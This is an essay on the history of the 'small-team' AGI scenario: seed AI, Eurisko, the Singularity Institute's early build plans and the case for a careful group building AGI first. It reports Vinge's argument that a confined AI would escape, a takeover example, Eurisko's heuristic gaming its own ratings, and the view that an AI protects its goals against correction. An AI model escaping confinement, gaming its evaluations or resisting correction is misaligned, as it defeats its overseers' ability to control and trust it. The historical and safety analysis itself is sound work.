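# The small-team breakthrough scenario and safety groups' plans to build AGI themselves

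## What the small-team scenario claims

In the small-team breakthrough scenario, a few programmers hit on a new idea about how minds work, turn it into a program, and run it on ordinary computers. The program improves itself, passes human ability, and is soon so far ahead of everyone else that its goals determine what happens to the world. Around 2000, some of the first people to worry about such machines thought this was the most likely way for one to arrive. If they were right, it mattered a great deal who wrote the program, and a few of them concluded that they should do it themselves. The Singularity Institute began in 2000 as an attempt to be that team. A later nickname for the scenario is "brain in a box in a basement".

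Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it lasts hours to months, and local if it happens inside one project while the rest of the world changes little. Compute is the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI systems.

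Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement. It differs from ordinary machine learning because the learning procedure itself gets better. A chess program that learns from its games gets better at chess, but its learning procedure stays as its programmers wrote it.

The small-team scenario usually starts from a seed AI, a term invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. In his account, the program makes itself more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or is intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology.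 The entry on seed AI at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky set up later, describes an initial program of minimal intelligence that reaches human level only after many rounds of rewriting.

### Five claims that can fail separately

The scenario sounds like one prediction. It is at least five.

1. The obstacle is missing ideas. What separates existing programs from AGI is insight into how intelligence works, more than money, data or machines.
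2. A small team can find those ideas and code them.
3. Modest hardware is enough, of the kind that a small organisation can buy.
4. Takeoff is fast and local.
5. The first system settles the outcome. Whoever builds it, or the system itself, gets a lead that nobody can undo.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. The missing ideas might exist but take ten thousand researchers to find. A finished AGI might run on a desktop computer even if the experiments that led to it needed a warehouse full of computers. Takeoff might be fast for many projects at once. And one project might get far ahead but not determine the outcome, because a government confiscates its computers or a rival steals its code.

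The whole scenario is therefore much less likely than any one of its claims. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 17%. Not all of the scenario's proponents accepted all five claims, and some of the writers they relied on expected a huge, expensive machine.

### From one clever machine to an explosion

The classic argument for a rapid takeoff comes from the British statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer could presumably improve on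 it, though Good left this step implicit. The improved machine could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

Good also responded to the objection that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, since human reproduction produces brains more cheaply. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could make it ultraintelligent by doubling the cost.

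Good's argument is better than its brevity suggests, but he goes too far in saying that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher J. S. Hall pointed out that even if people can build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another equal, it doesn't follow that either could build a better one. Good's definition avoids this problem by starting with a machine far more intelligent than we are. But he still has to explain how to get from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence, and he offers only a guess about doubling the cost.

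Good's argument has a second gap, which concerns the size of the improvements. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements can continue forever without adding up to more than twice the first. An explosion requires improvements that stay the same size or grow, and Good gave no reason to expect that. He also didn't say how long each step would take.

The timescale came later, from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He considered what would follow "a month or two (or a day or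 two)" later, but admitted that he had only analogies to go on. His main analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans.

He expected a fast takeoff, but not one that would come from a small team in particular. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI, and that the Internet might get there first.

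Vinge was closer to the later small-team view on whether the first system settles the outcome, and he was more pessimistic than Good. He thought confinement was impractical. He compared it to being locked in your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would almost certainly come up with helpful advice that also set you free. He thought strict built-in rules would fail because they would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Laws against building such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He thought people could still choose the starting conditions, much as a small nudge can set off an avalanche in one direction rather than another, and this view could easily lead someone to want to choose those conditions themselves.

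### How much computer the first machine needs

The claim about modest hardware had the least support among these early writers. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, made of simple connected units modelled loosely on brain cells. He estimated that simulating all the neurons in a human being would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. But he thought it "just possible" that a computer made of reliable parts could get by with far fewer operations than the brain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain probably spends much of its activity on redundancy.

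Three of Vinge's four routes depended largely on hardware, and he based his dates on the steady improvement of computers. Participants at a 1992 workshop he described disagreed widely about how far hardware still had to go. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people usually assume, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

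Vinge expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts, so the first self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware is already plentiful when the right program first runs, takeoff could be faster, because the program can be sped up or copied without anyone building a new factory. What counts as "modest" also changes over time. A machine that only a national laboratory could afford in 1993 might fit under a desk twenty years later, so a small team that waited long enough could have the hardware it needed without a large budget.

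John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, made a bolder version of the claim. In *What is artificial intelligence?*, a set of answers for lay readers, he acknowledged that some people thought much faster computers were necessary, but his own opinion was that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". On that view, the only obstacle is a lack of ideas. His opinion could be tested only by writing the program.

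### Eurisko

One existing program, Eurisko, seemed to show what an early seed AI might look like. Its creator, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had written an earlier program called AM for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for modifying concepts and judging which results were interesting. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that AM worked its way from sets to arithmetic and prime numbers, but that the share of its new concepts that were good then fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics for sets were poor guides to number theory, and that the program needed a way to make new heuristics.

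Eurisko was Lenat's attempt to supply it. Its main device was to store each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so that heuristics could operate on heuristics (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). The program could generalise a rule that had worked often, record how the new version performed, and drop it if it failed.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat, who had never played the game, typed in 146 concepts from it. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most human entrants brought about twenty large ships, each with one huge gun, which the game's designers had calculated was the best kind of fleet. Eurisko started with a similar fleet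 and gradually changed it to 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the 1981 national tournament, where most opponents resigned within a round or two. After the organisers changed the rules, Eurisko won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet.

Lenat's program resembled a seed AI. He was one researcher using desk-sized Xerox machines that he left running overnight, yet his program beat experienced people in a field where he was a novice. The program could also edit parts of itself. Lenat had given it descriptions of about half of its own functions, and it sometimes made its code faster by replacing one test with another that took less computation.

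Lenat acknowledged Eurisko's limits in his paper. The Traveller work took 1,300 hours of computer time, and about every twelve hours Lenat reviewed the results, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Many of the discoveries were loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew, 100, after the first hit.

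The program was worse at modifying itself than at designing fleets. Most of its edits to its own code were useless or introduced bugs, and every change to the code that controlled its main loop caused a bug. Lenat eventually worked out that one new heuristic had earned nearly the highest possible rating by finding highly rated discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had access to all of the code, including any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually had to put a small layer of it off limits to them. Another rule called for removing all machine-made heuristics as terrible, but fortunately it was among the first that the program deleted.

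So Eurisko is evidence that a program can find useful rules its author did not know, but it is poor evidence for recursive self-improvement, because the gains did not compound. After about 500 hours of running in elementary mathematics, it had found no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. Lenat never released the source code, which added to the program's mystique. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a LessWrong post, notes that Lenat's later work based on Eurisko seems to have produced little of practical use. It also reports that Yudkowsky worried that rebuilding the program could be dangerous.

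### Why a small team seemed enough

Expecting a small team to make the breakthrough would not have seemed strange in 2000, because the field had always worked on a small scale. The 1956 Dartmouth College summer workshop that launched it ran on a $7,500 grant. AM was a doctoral project, and Eurisko was mostly the work of one person with a few collaborators. If individuals had written the most interesting programs so far, an individual might also write the next one.

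Progress also seemed to depend on ideas. For years Lenat tried to make heuristics improve heuristics, with terrible results, because each rule consisted of two big blocks of code and almost any change to a block broke it. When he split the rules into many small labelled parts, cutting the average piece from sixty lines to three, the same kinds of modifications began to produce good rules. Anyone who saw this could reasonably suspect that AGI was a few such ideas away.

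McCarthy thought that the answer would look obvious afterwards. In the interview *AI will be simple*, he imagined a textbook on AI written after two hundred years of effort, and said that its hardest chapter would explain why nobody had thought of it two hundred years earlier. This favours the view that ideas are what is missing, but it supports the small-team scenario less than it seems to, because an idea short enough for one person to write down can still take generations to find. McCarthy's own example was logic, where Leibniz invented binary numbers and the next simple step, Boole's propositional calculus, took another 150 years.

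Neural networks, the expensive approach Good had favored, had produced comparatively little by 2000, and few people took them as evidence that size alone would produce general ability. But nobody had tried them at anything like the scale he had in mind, so the results showed only what small budgets could achieve. In 1965, Good had already doubted that anyone would put up more than about a hundred million pounds for an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought even this sum might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

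## The Singularity Institute's first plan, 1999–2003

In *The Plan to Singularity*, the first detailed plan for building a seed AI, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that the job would take a whole industry rather than a small team, and proposed a nonprofit Singularity Institute to get that industry started. He published the plan on 1 January 2000 and announced a target date of 2010, provided that work began soon. By April 2001 he had added a note that reversed the organisational half of the plan, so that a private research team would design the seed AI by itself.

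### An industry first, then a mind

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would come before nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he feared a nanotechnological war in particular. He saw a superhuman AI as the best hope of preventing this. He was clear that these dates were deadlines, not forecasts. Both technologies might develop more slowly, but he didn't want to count on it. The deadlines aren't evidence of how long the work would take, and much of the plan is an attempt to speed it up.

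He did not think one organisation could develop a seed AI fast enough. It would need a huge amount of original code and design, and a project working alone would use up its money debugging a few simple algorithms. He considered a mind "too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. So he wanted to copy the way the Web had grown. A small group would develop the core of the AI and publish the source code. Volunteers would improve it, as they had improved Linux, and companies would build products on top of it. He argued that each brilliant idea would attract more programmers to an open project, instead of adding to its expenses as it would in a closed one.

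Companies also needed a reason to take part. Yudkowsky wanted to offer them an AI that made software cheaper to write and debug. He distrusted the usual, grander promise that AI would replace human experts. By his figures, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so the potential savings were large. The product would also be a step towards a seed AI, because an AI that is good at working on programs can eventually work on itself.

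To explain why an AI might be good at this, he pointed to the visual cortex, which lets people take in a scene without effort. People have no comparable brain region for source code, so a programmer has to reason about a program piece by piece, which Yudkowsky compared to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. He wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex" for this purpose. When someone on a mailing list asked in June 1999 what kind of simulated world the AI would live in, Yudkowsky replied that it needed none, because code was already its native environment.

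The codic cortex was a domain module, or "domdule", the basic building block of the design. A domdule gives the AI what it needs to think about one subject. In the plan's cash-flow example, the module needs data structures that represent payments and balances, and many small routines that detect simple facts about them, such as a similarity or a trend. It has to connect those facts to causes and goals, so that the system records what each payment is for. It also has to produce a design that achieves a given goal. A programmer would write the module, and the AI could then apply skills it already had, such as looking for anomalies, to cash flow.

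### From Flare to Elisson

Yudkowsky planned backwards from the finished seed AI. The first step was to build Flare, a new programming language. A Flare program's code, data and running state would all be in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach labels to things. He reasoned that people think by attaching facts to things, so a language that worked this way would be closer to thought. Python would do for a prototype, but he put Flare first because it was easier to build and explain than an AI, and because he could hand it over to someone else. At that point Flare consisted of half a megabyte of private notes, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware".

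The next step was Aicore, the AI architecture. Its first release, Chrystalyn, would have domdules, a system of goals, and at least as much ability to work on itself as Eurisko. It would not be able to redesign its own architecture or learn a new subject on its own. Programmers would write its routines by hand, each with a fixed meaning, and the name refers to this rigidity. Even so, Yudkowsky hoped it would spot bugs and move programs from one operating system to another.

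Later releases would combine Flare and Aicore, so that the programming language had some common sense. Copies of the AI around the world would also use a "Planetary AI Pool" to share what they had learned. For instance, a word processor that had found a useful trick could pass it on to others. Yudkowsky worried that the pool might collect all the easy improvements in its first two days and then produce nothing interesting, which was roughly what had happened to Eurisko in mathematics.

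After a few years of this, the modules for understanding code would be good enough to make a self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. This one would translate any program into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. The AI could then optimize every part of its own program.

Yudkowsky knew that making a program faster does not make it more intelligent. He expected the result to be a superbly optimised system with all kinds of coding tricks that still could not do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation, and that would lack a "fundamental spark of creativity". The last step, a research project called Elisson, had to supply that spark. Its staff would try to duplicate every useful detail of human thought, and would explain the entire design to the AI in a form it could modify. He thought Elisson might need a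 centralised effort and an immense amount of top-level talent.

So even in the open-source version, a single project would probably build the seed AI, and the industry would supply it with tools, money and experienced people. Yudkowsky also guessed that an institute of a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity if it had unlimited time. That guess is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mind is too complex for any one project to build, unless the volunteers did most of the work. It makes more sense if he wanted an industry mainly for speed.

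The plan ends with a fast and local takeoff. Once Elisson showed real promise, the institute would run it on whatever computers it had in the basement, or quietly spend a couple of million dollars to rent a supercomputer for a few days. Yudkowsky had dropped an earlier idea of running it across the Internet, largely because that would invite opposition and regulation. The AI would pass quickly through human level and design nanotechnology, probably within days, using cheap laboratory equipment the institute had bought in advance. Tiny machines would then spread across the world and disable nuclear weapons.

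He argued that takeoff would be fast because a smarter AI would be better at improving itself, whereas evolution didn't get better at designing brains as apes got smarter. He therefore saw no particular reason for the AI to get stuck where evolution had left us. That's a decent argument against a long pause at exactly human level, but it doesn't show that the AI would get that far, since the same process could run out of improvements well below human level.

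Yudkowsky scheduled only the early steps, since he thought it pointless to schedule anything after the first Aicore. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year, and a version of Chrystalyn that did something impressive within two or three. He did not expect many users in less than four years, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt slightly unrealistic. That left six years for everything else. He called all the development times wild guesses.

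### The private team

Yudkowsky reversed the plan after he changed his theory of how to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, had circulated a half-finished design that already included domdules. In May 2000 he replaced it with a new version, and Yudkowsky's announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". Two months later, on 22 July, he and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on a mailing list, founded the Singularity Institute. (The date is from *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute.)

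Yudkowsky then added a note to the plan, calling much of it obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. The long series of languages and releases was reduced to three stages in the growth of one seed AI. He attributed the changes mainly to better understanding. The new theory might let the institute develop a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought, and it could fall back on the old plan if the work turned out to be harder than expected.

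Yudkowsky was comparing one set of design documents with another. No part of the system existed yet when he reduced his estimate from more than any single project could manage to something within reach of one team. A better theory can make a job smaller, because if you know what to build, you don't need thousands of people to explore the alternatives. The note is more cautious than the May announcement, and says only that the theory "may" have this effect.

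The new theory also treated minds as complex. The institute published a long account of it, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, in May 2001. Yudkowsky (2002) developed it further in a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He blamed AI's failures on the hope that intelligence has a single essence, which he called "physics envy". Physicists look for a few equations that lie behind many phenomena, and AI researchers had similarly looked for one principle behind thought, such as logic or parallel processing. Each project tried one idea and abandoned it when it failed. In his view, intelligence comes from many specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body.

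Yudkowsky thought AI research had gone wrong by searching for the kind of answer McCarthy had imagined, one that would look obvious in hindsight. He had already written in the plan that a seed AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He argued that earlier researchers had small projects and feeble computers, so they naturally favoured theories that promised success with those resources. People could train neural networks on many kinds of problem, given enough computing power, but he did not count that as general intelligence, and he thought the comparison with human brains was hype.

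### Five layers

The 2002 chapter divides a mind into five layers. The bottom layer is code, which corresponds to neurons in people. Above it are the sensory modalities, such as vision, which programmers can largely write by hand. The third layer is concepts, which a mind has to learn by noticing what a group of experiences has in common. The concept of a butterfly is an example, since the human visual cortex handles edges, shading and motion but contains nothing specific to butterflies. The fourth layer is thoughts, which combine concepts into a mental image, as when someone who has only seen green grass imagines red grass. The top layer is deliberation, in which a mind uses sequences of thoughts to explain something or work out a plan.

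Yudkowsky thought older programs had merged these layers. A programmer would type in a symbol called "butterfly", link it to other symbols, and treat the result as knowledge about butterflies. The program had no stored experience of butterflies from which to form a richer concept.

Yudkowsky thought a small team could build a mind with all these parts because the first version could be bad. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on specialised abilities before general intelligence appeared, and it could not plan ahead. Human designers could build a primitive version of every part, enough for a "complete but imbecilic mind", and then use whatever intelligence it had to help with the rest. The codic cortex reappears here as a "sensory modality for code". With it, he thought, even a fairly primitive general intelligence might program better than people do.

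This is the strongest part of the case for a private team, but the chapter also gives good reasons to doubt it. Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement only starts to help once there is some intelligence already, and that it is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He listed four stages in the division of labour between the programmers and the AI. At first the AI helps about as much as an ordinary optimising compiler. Then it improves a handful of its own components, and in the third stage it takes over a significant share of the work. In the fourth it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, though they are still better at it, or at least have more time. In a message from February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, with 10% for self-improvement and 10% for Friendliness (giving the AI good goals).

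If those numbers are roughly right, a small team has to do most of the work before its AI can help much. Yudkowsky also thought that evolution had probably put more design work into the simpler levels of the brain than a programming team of reasonable size could match. He had good arguments that a working seed AI would improve quickly, but they are weak evidence about how many people it takes to make one work.

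He also put the raw computing power of a human being far above that of any supercomputer of the time. But hardware was quickly getting cheaper, and a project with an impressive result might attract enough money to give its AI hundreds of times as much computing power. A brain cannot be expanded this way. By his figures, the prefrontal cortex had grown sixfold relative to other primates over five million years of human evolution, while computers that doubled in power every 18 months would become six times as powerful in about four years.

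*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001), a message to a mailing list, describes the path from a primitive mind to a powerful one most clearly. The first goal was to get each part working separately. The second was to get all the parts to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers would plan in advance but which would run on general machinery. The programmers would then write a concept by hand, such as "three billiard balls", delete it, and put the AI in a simple world where forming it again would be useful. The AI might also learn tic-tac-toe at some point in this process.

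This work belonged to the first of three stages, the attempt to reach general intelligence. In the second, the AI would use that intelligence to redesign itself and replace its Flare code with its own machine code. After that, the work would be more like teaching than programming. In the third stage, the AI would raise its skills to human level, or acquire more hardware, and continue to the Singularity.

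Yudkowsky used the term "hard takeoff" for the point at which an AI needs no significant further help from people and does not stop improving until it is well past them. He thought this would probably happen after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but before it was as intelligent as a human. He believed he knew how to do enough to cause a hard takeoff, but he didn't know which parts were necessary, so a careful team had to allow for one as early as the first stage, when the AI might still be learning tic-tac-toe.

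### What the institute built

The institute turned very little of this into software. It launched the Flare programming language, the easiest part of the old plan, as an open-source project on 23 July 2001. Less than two weeks later, Yudkowsky wrote that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", though he still considered the language necessary. The institute dropped Flare within a year. According to Wikipedia, it had concluded that inventing a language to tackle AI showed ignorance of the problem's theoretical foundations. By 2005 it was tentatively planning to use C++ or Java instead.

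The AI project had not begun by May 2004. Tyler Emerson, the institute's new executive director and second full-time employee, described it in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, as an "upcoming" project to produce the world's first AGI (Emerson 2004). He reported that the design, a more elaborate successor to the five layers, was nearly complete, but that the institute would not start building until it had a good enough theory of Friendliness. In the meantime it wanted to assemble a team, which so far had two people, including Yudkowsky.

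Emerson sent readers to a page called "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" for the requirements. The institute was looking for Singularitarians, meaning people committed to bringing about the Singularity, who also knew software engineering and cognitive science. It wanted the best people it could find, and said some might be able to start immediately. In the plan of 2000, Yudkowsky had wanted committed people at the top, partly so that nobody would lose their nerve when it was time to run the final program. But he had also warned against treating believers as better programmers, because an open-source project needs everyone it can get. A private team did not need many volunteers, and the institute now asked for commitment as well as skill.

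The institute had little money. In March and April 2004 the bulletin lists $8,600 in single donations, $7,000 of it from one person, and monthly pledges totaling $280. Emerson was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. A campaign later that year raised $35,000 in three months. Yudkowsky had expected to begin with one or two developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once a major sponsor appeared, but the institute was still at the first stage. A small private team was the only plan it had any chance of affording, whatever the merits of the new theory.

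### Novamente and Adaptive AI

Other small groups were trying to build AGI at about the same time, and two had got further. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had led the AI work at Webmind Inc., where as many as 45 people worked on an "AI Engine" over three years before the company ran out of money in April 2001. *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002) describes its successor, Novamente, which had eight people, most of them in Brazil. They had a 300-page mathematical design and had implemented about 20% of the system, which did some interesting data mining but not much that resembled general intelligence.

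Goertzel thought in hindsight that Webmind's team had been too big, but he also thought his later team of eight was too small. He estimated that the eight would need three to five years to finish and test the system, and that another five to ten excellent people could cut this to one or two. Even the longest estimate ended in 2007, and Novamente had not built an AGI by the end of that year.

The team also had trouble adding people. Several had tried to join in the previous year, and one had partly succeeded. The ideas were difficult, the members had worked together for four years and communicated in shorthand, and few outsiders could afford to work full time without pay. A recruit had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and spend a couple of months reading before getting a small trial task. Yudkowsky's open-source plan would have avoided this disadvantage of a small closed team if it had worked.

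Peter Voss's company, Adaptive AI, planned to hire even fewer people. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described a prototype that was supposed to learn anything and to improve its own abilities through self-directed learning. By December he had a system far enough along to need training and testing. Voss (2002), in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, advertised for one or two full-time people in Los Angeles and offered to pay them mainly in "equity and satisfaction".

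Money was a problem for all three projects. Goertzel paid new members in shares of a company that made no significant profit, and his team divided its time between AGI and data-mining products it hoped to sell. He had considered open source, but thought investors would prefer proprietary code and he had no time to manage volunteers. He said he would probably reconsider if offered enough money.

Goertzel was also less worried than the Singularity Institute about starting to build. His team was already writing Novamente, which he believed could begin a hard takeoff once complete. The Institute believed the same about its own design, and by 2004 it had decided for this reason to wait until it could show that the result would be good for humanity.

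## Why the builders thought they had to be first, 2001–2011

The Singularity Institute's founders began by trying to reach superhuman AI as quickly as possible. In 2024 the institute, by then called MIRI, said its founders had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. If so, it hardly mattered who built the machine, and the main worry was that nanotechnology might wipe everyone out first. Within a few years Yudkowsky had come to think that a self-improving AI would be fatal to humanity unless its designers got its goals right. He concluded that the institute still had to build one, and had to do it before anyone less careful did.

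### From acceleration to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendliness by behaviour. An AI that makes plans in the real world should benefit people and not harm them, however far it improves. He expected it to improve quickly and far past human level, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is not too clever, or only while it believes something false. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain it by force, so its safety had to depend on its own goals.

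He did not want to write those goals as a list of rules. He imagined a planet where two political factions both want fewer car accidents and disagree only about which side of the road is safer to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller should find out which side has fewer accidents and send the cars there, whichever faction its programmers belong to. Ideally, it would also do the right thing on moral questions, even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, a perfect AI would redesign itself to match.

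The book is optimistic about this. Sceptics often described an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the story is disturbing only because everyone can tell that the AI has behaved badly. If designers could give an AI whatever people use to make that judgement, they might not have to compromise at all. But an AI could know what people would call unfriendly and have no wish to avoid it, so the designers would have to get its motives right as well as its understanding.

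MIRI says that it shifted its focus to this problem around 2003, but the book came out in June 2001, and the institute's early tax forms already gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explains most of the gap. He had once believed that the Singularity was "invulnerable", and that if humanity survived long enough to reach it, it would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not emotionally believe that he could fail, and he compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. He dated the real change to late 2002, when he saw that he could do everything he was supposed to do and nature could still kill him, and decided that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

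He was designing for Friendliness in 2001, but took the possibility of failure seriously only at the end of 2002, and the institute's priorities followed. He gave this account six years later, and it may be neater than what happened, but it has some support from his February 2002 estimate that Friendliness would be only a tenth of the work.

### The case for going first

Goertzel, who was still building his own AGI, complained that the institute had never set out its argument clearly in one place. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, had to assemble a version himself. The case for building, as opposed to just worrying, needs roughly these premises:

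1. Someone will build AGI, whatever the institute does.
2. Nobody can add safety afterwards. The designers have to build it in from the start.
3. The first AGI to pass some threshold gains a lead that nobody can overcome.
4. Most people trying to build AGI will not take enough care.

It follows that a careful group has to be first.

The argument about the lead is the most developed part of the builders' reasoning. Yudkowsky (2008) set it out in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter he had drafted by August 2006. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. A majoritarian one needs most people, or a majority in a legislature, and a local one needs a single group with enough talent and money. He thought local strategies were usually the most practical, because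 raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than pushing through a global political change.

The kind of strategy that can work depends on how much damage one bad AI can do. If the damage is limited, it is enough for most projects to get it right. Most researchers don't want to build a harmful AI, they can copy one another's successes, and the law can penalise the careless. But if one bad AI can destroy the world and no good AI can stop someone from building it, every project has to get it right forever, and Yudkowsky thought humanity would then be doomed. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where sooner or later you deal the ace of clubs. Voluntary limits on some AIs would not help unless the limited AIs were strong enough to stop the unlimited ones.

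If the first AI past the threshold is powerful enough to prevent a hostile one from ever appearing, people only need to get Friendly AI right once, in one place. This first-mover effect would let a small group solve the problem, using the same power that makes the AI so dangerous. But the group must succeed on its first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

Yudkowsky's example of a first mover was the human species. We crossed some threshold a little earlier than chimpanzees, our close relatives, and ended up with all the technology. The example illustrates well how a small difference in ability can lead to a huge difference in power, but a rival AI project, unlike chimpanzees, could read the leader's papers, hire its engineers or steal its code.

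He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he did not claim to be certain, and argued that preparing for them needlessly was safer than being unprepared. If a group prepares for a jump that never comes, it can switch to helping the majority build Friendly AIs, and its technical work is still useful. If everyone prepares for slow progress and a jump comes, the result is a catastrophe. This is a good reason to do the research early but a much weaker reason to race, because a group that hurries to build in a world without sharp jumps only adds another dangerous project.

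### How well the premises hold up

It was reasonable to think that someone would eventually build AGI. Yudkowsky found it implausible that humans could go on for millions of years without any mind surpassing them, and other small teams were already trying to build it. But the institute needed to be first only if someone else was close, and in hindsight none of the small teams was.

He had also considered making people smarter instead. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations pursue human enhancement, if anyone would put up at least a hundred million dollars a year and solve the legal problems. By the time of the chapter he doubted that enhancement could come before AI. Scanning a brain into a computer and upgrading it would take more computing power than the brain has and a detailed understanding of how it works, and anyone who had both could probably build an AI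 already. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747, which would be harder than building the aeroplane. He wasn't confident about this, and said he might switch jobs if someone found an easier and safer way.

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, urged the institute in 2004 to put more effort into publicising the dangers of AI and preparing for human enhancement. Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argued that the plan to build was bad even given what people knew at the time. One reply defended Yudkowsky's choice, arguing that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them might just reach the same end sooner.

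The institute may also have helped make its own premise true. According to an article Dai cites, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The same reply points out that this came from talking about AGI, not from trying to build it, and that DeepMind probably never saw the institute as a competitor. That seems right, but a group that needed donors and recruits to build AGI could hardly keep quiet about it.

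Legg challenged the plan in the comments on Yudkowsky's post in 2008. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so a team that waited for it would probably not be the first to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that the two problems were not separate, and that "Do the right thing" was "not a module, it is the AI". He described Friendly AI as a kind of AGI research that ruled out large parts of the design space because they were unstable.

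He gave his clearest explanation of why he thought safety could not wait in a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez. He argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. By the same logic, an AI able to rewrite itself should protect whatever goals it starts with. This is good if the goals are good, but an AI with bad goals will resist anyone who tries to correct them, so its designers have to get the goals right before it becomes powerful.

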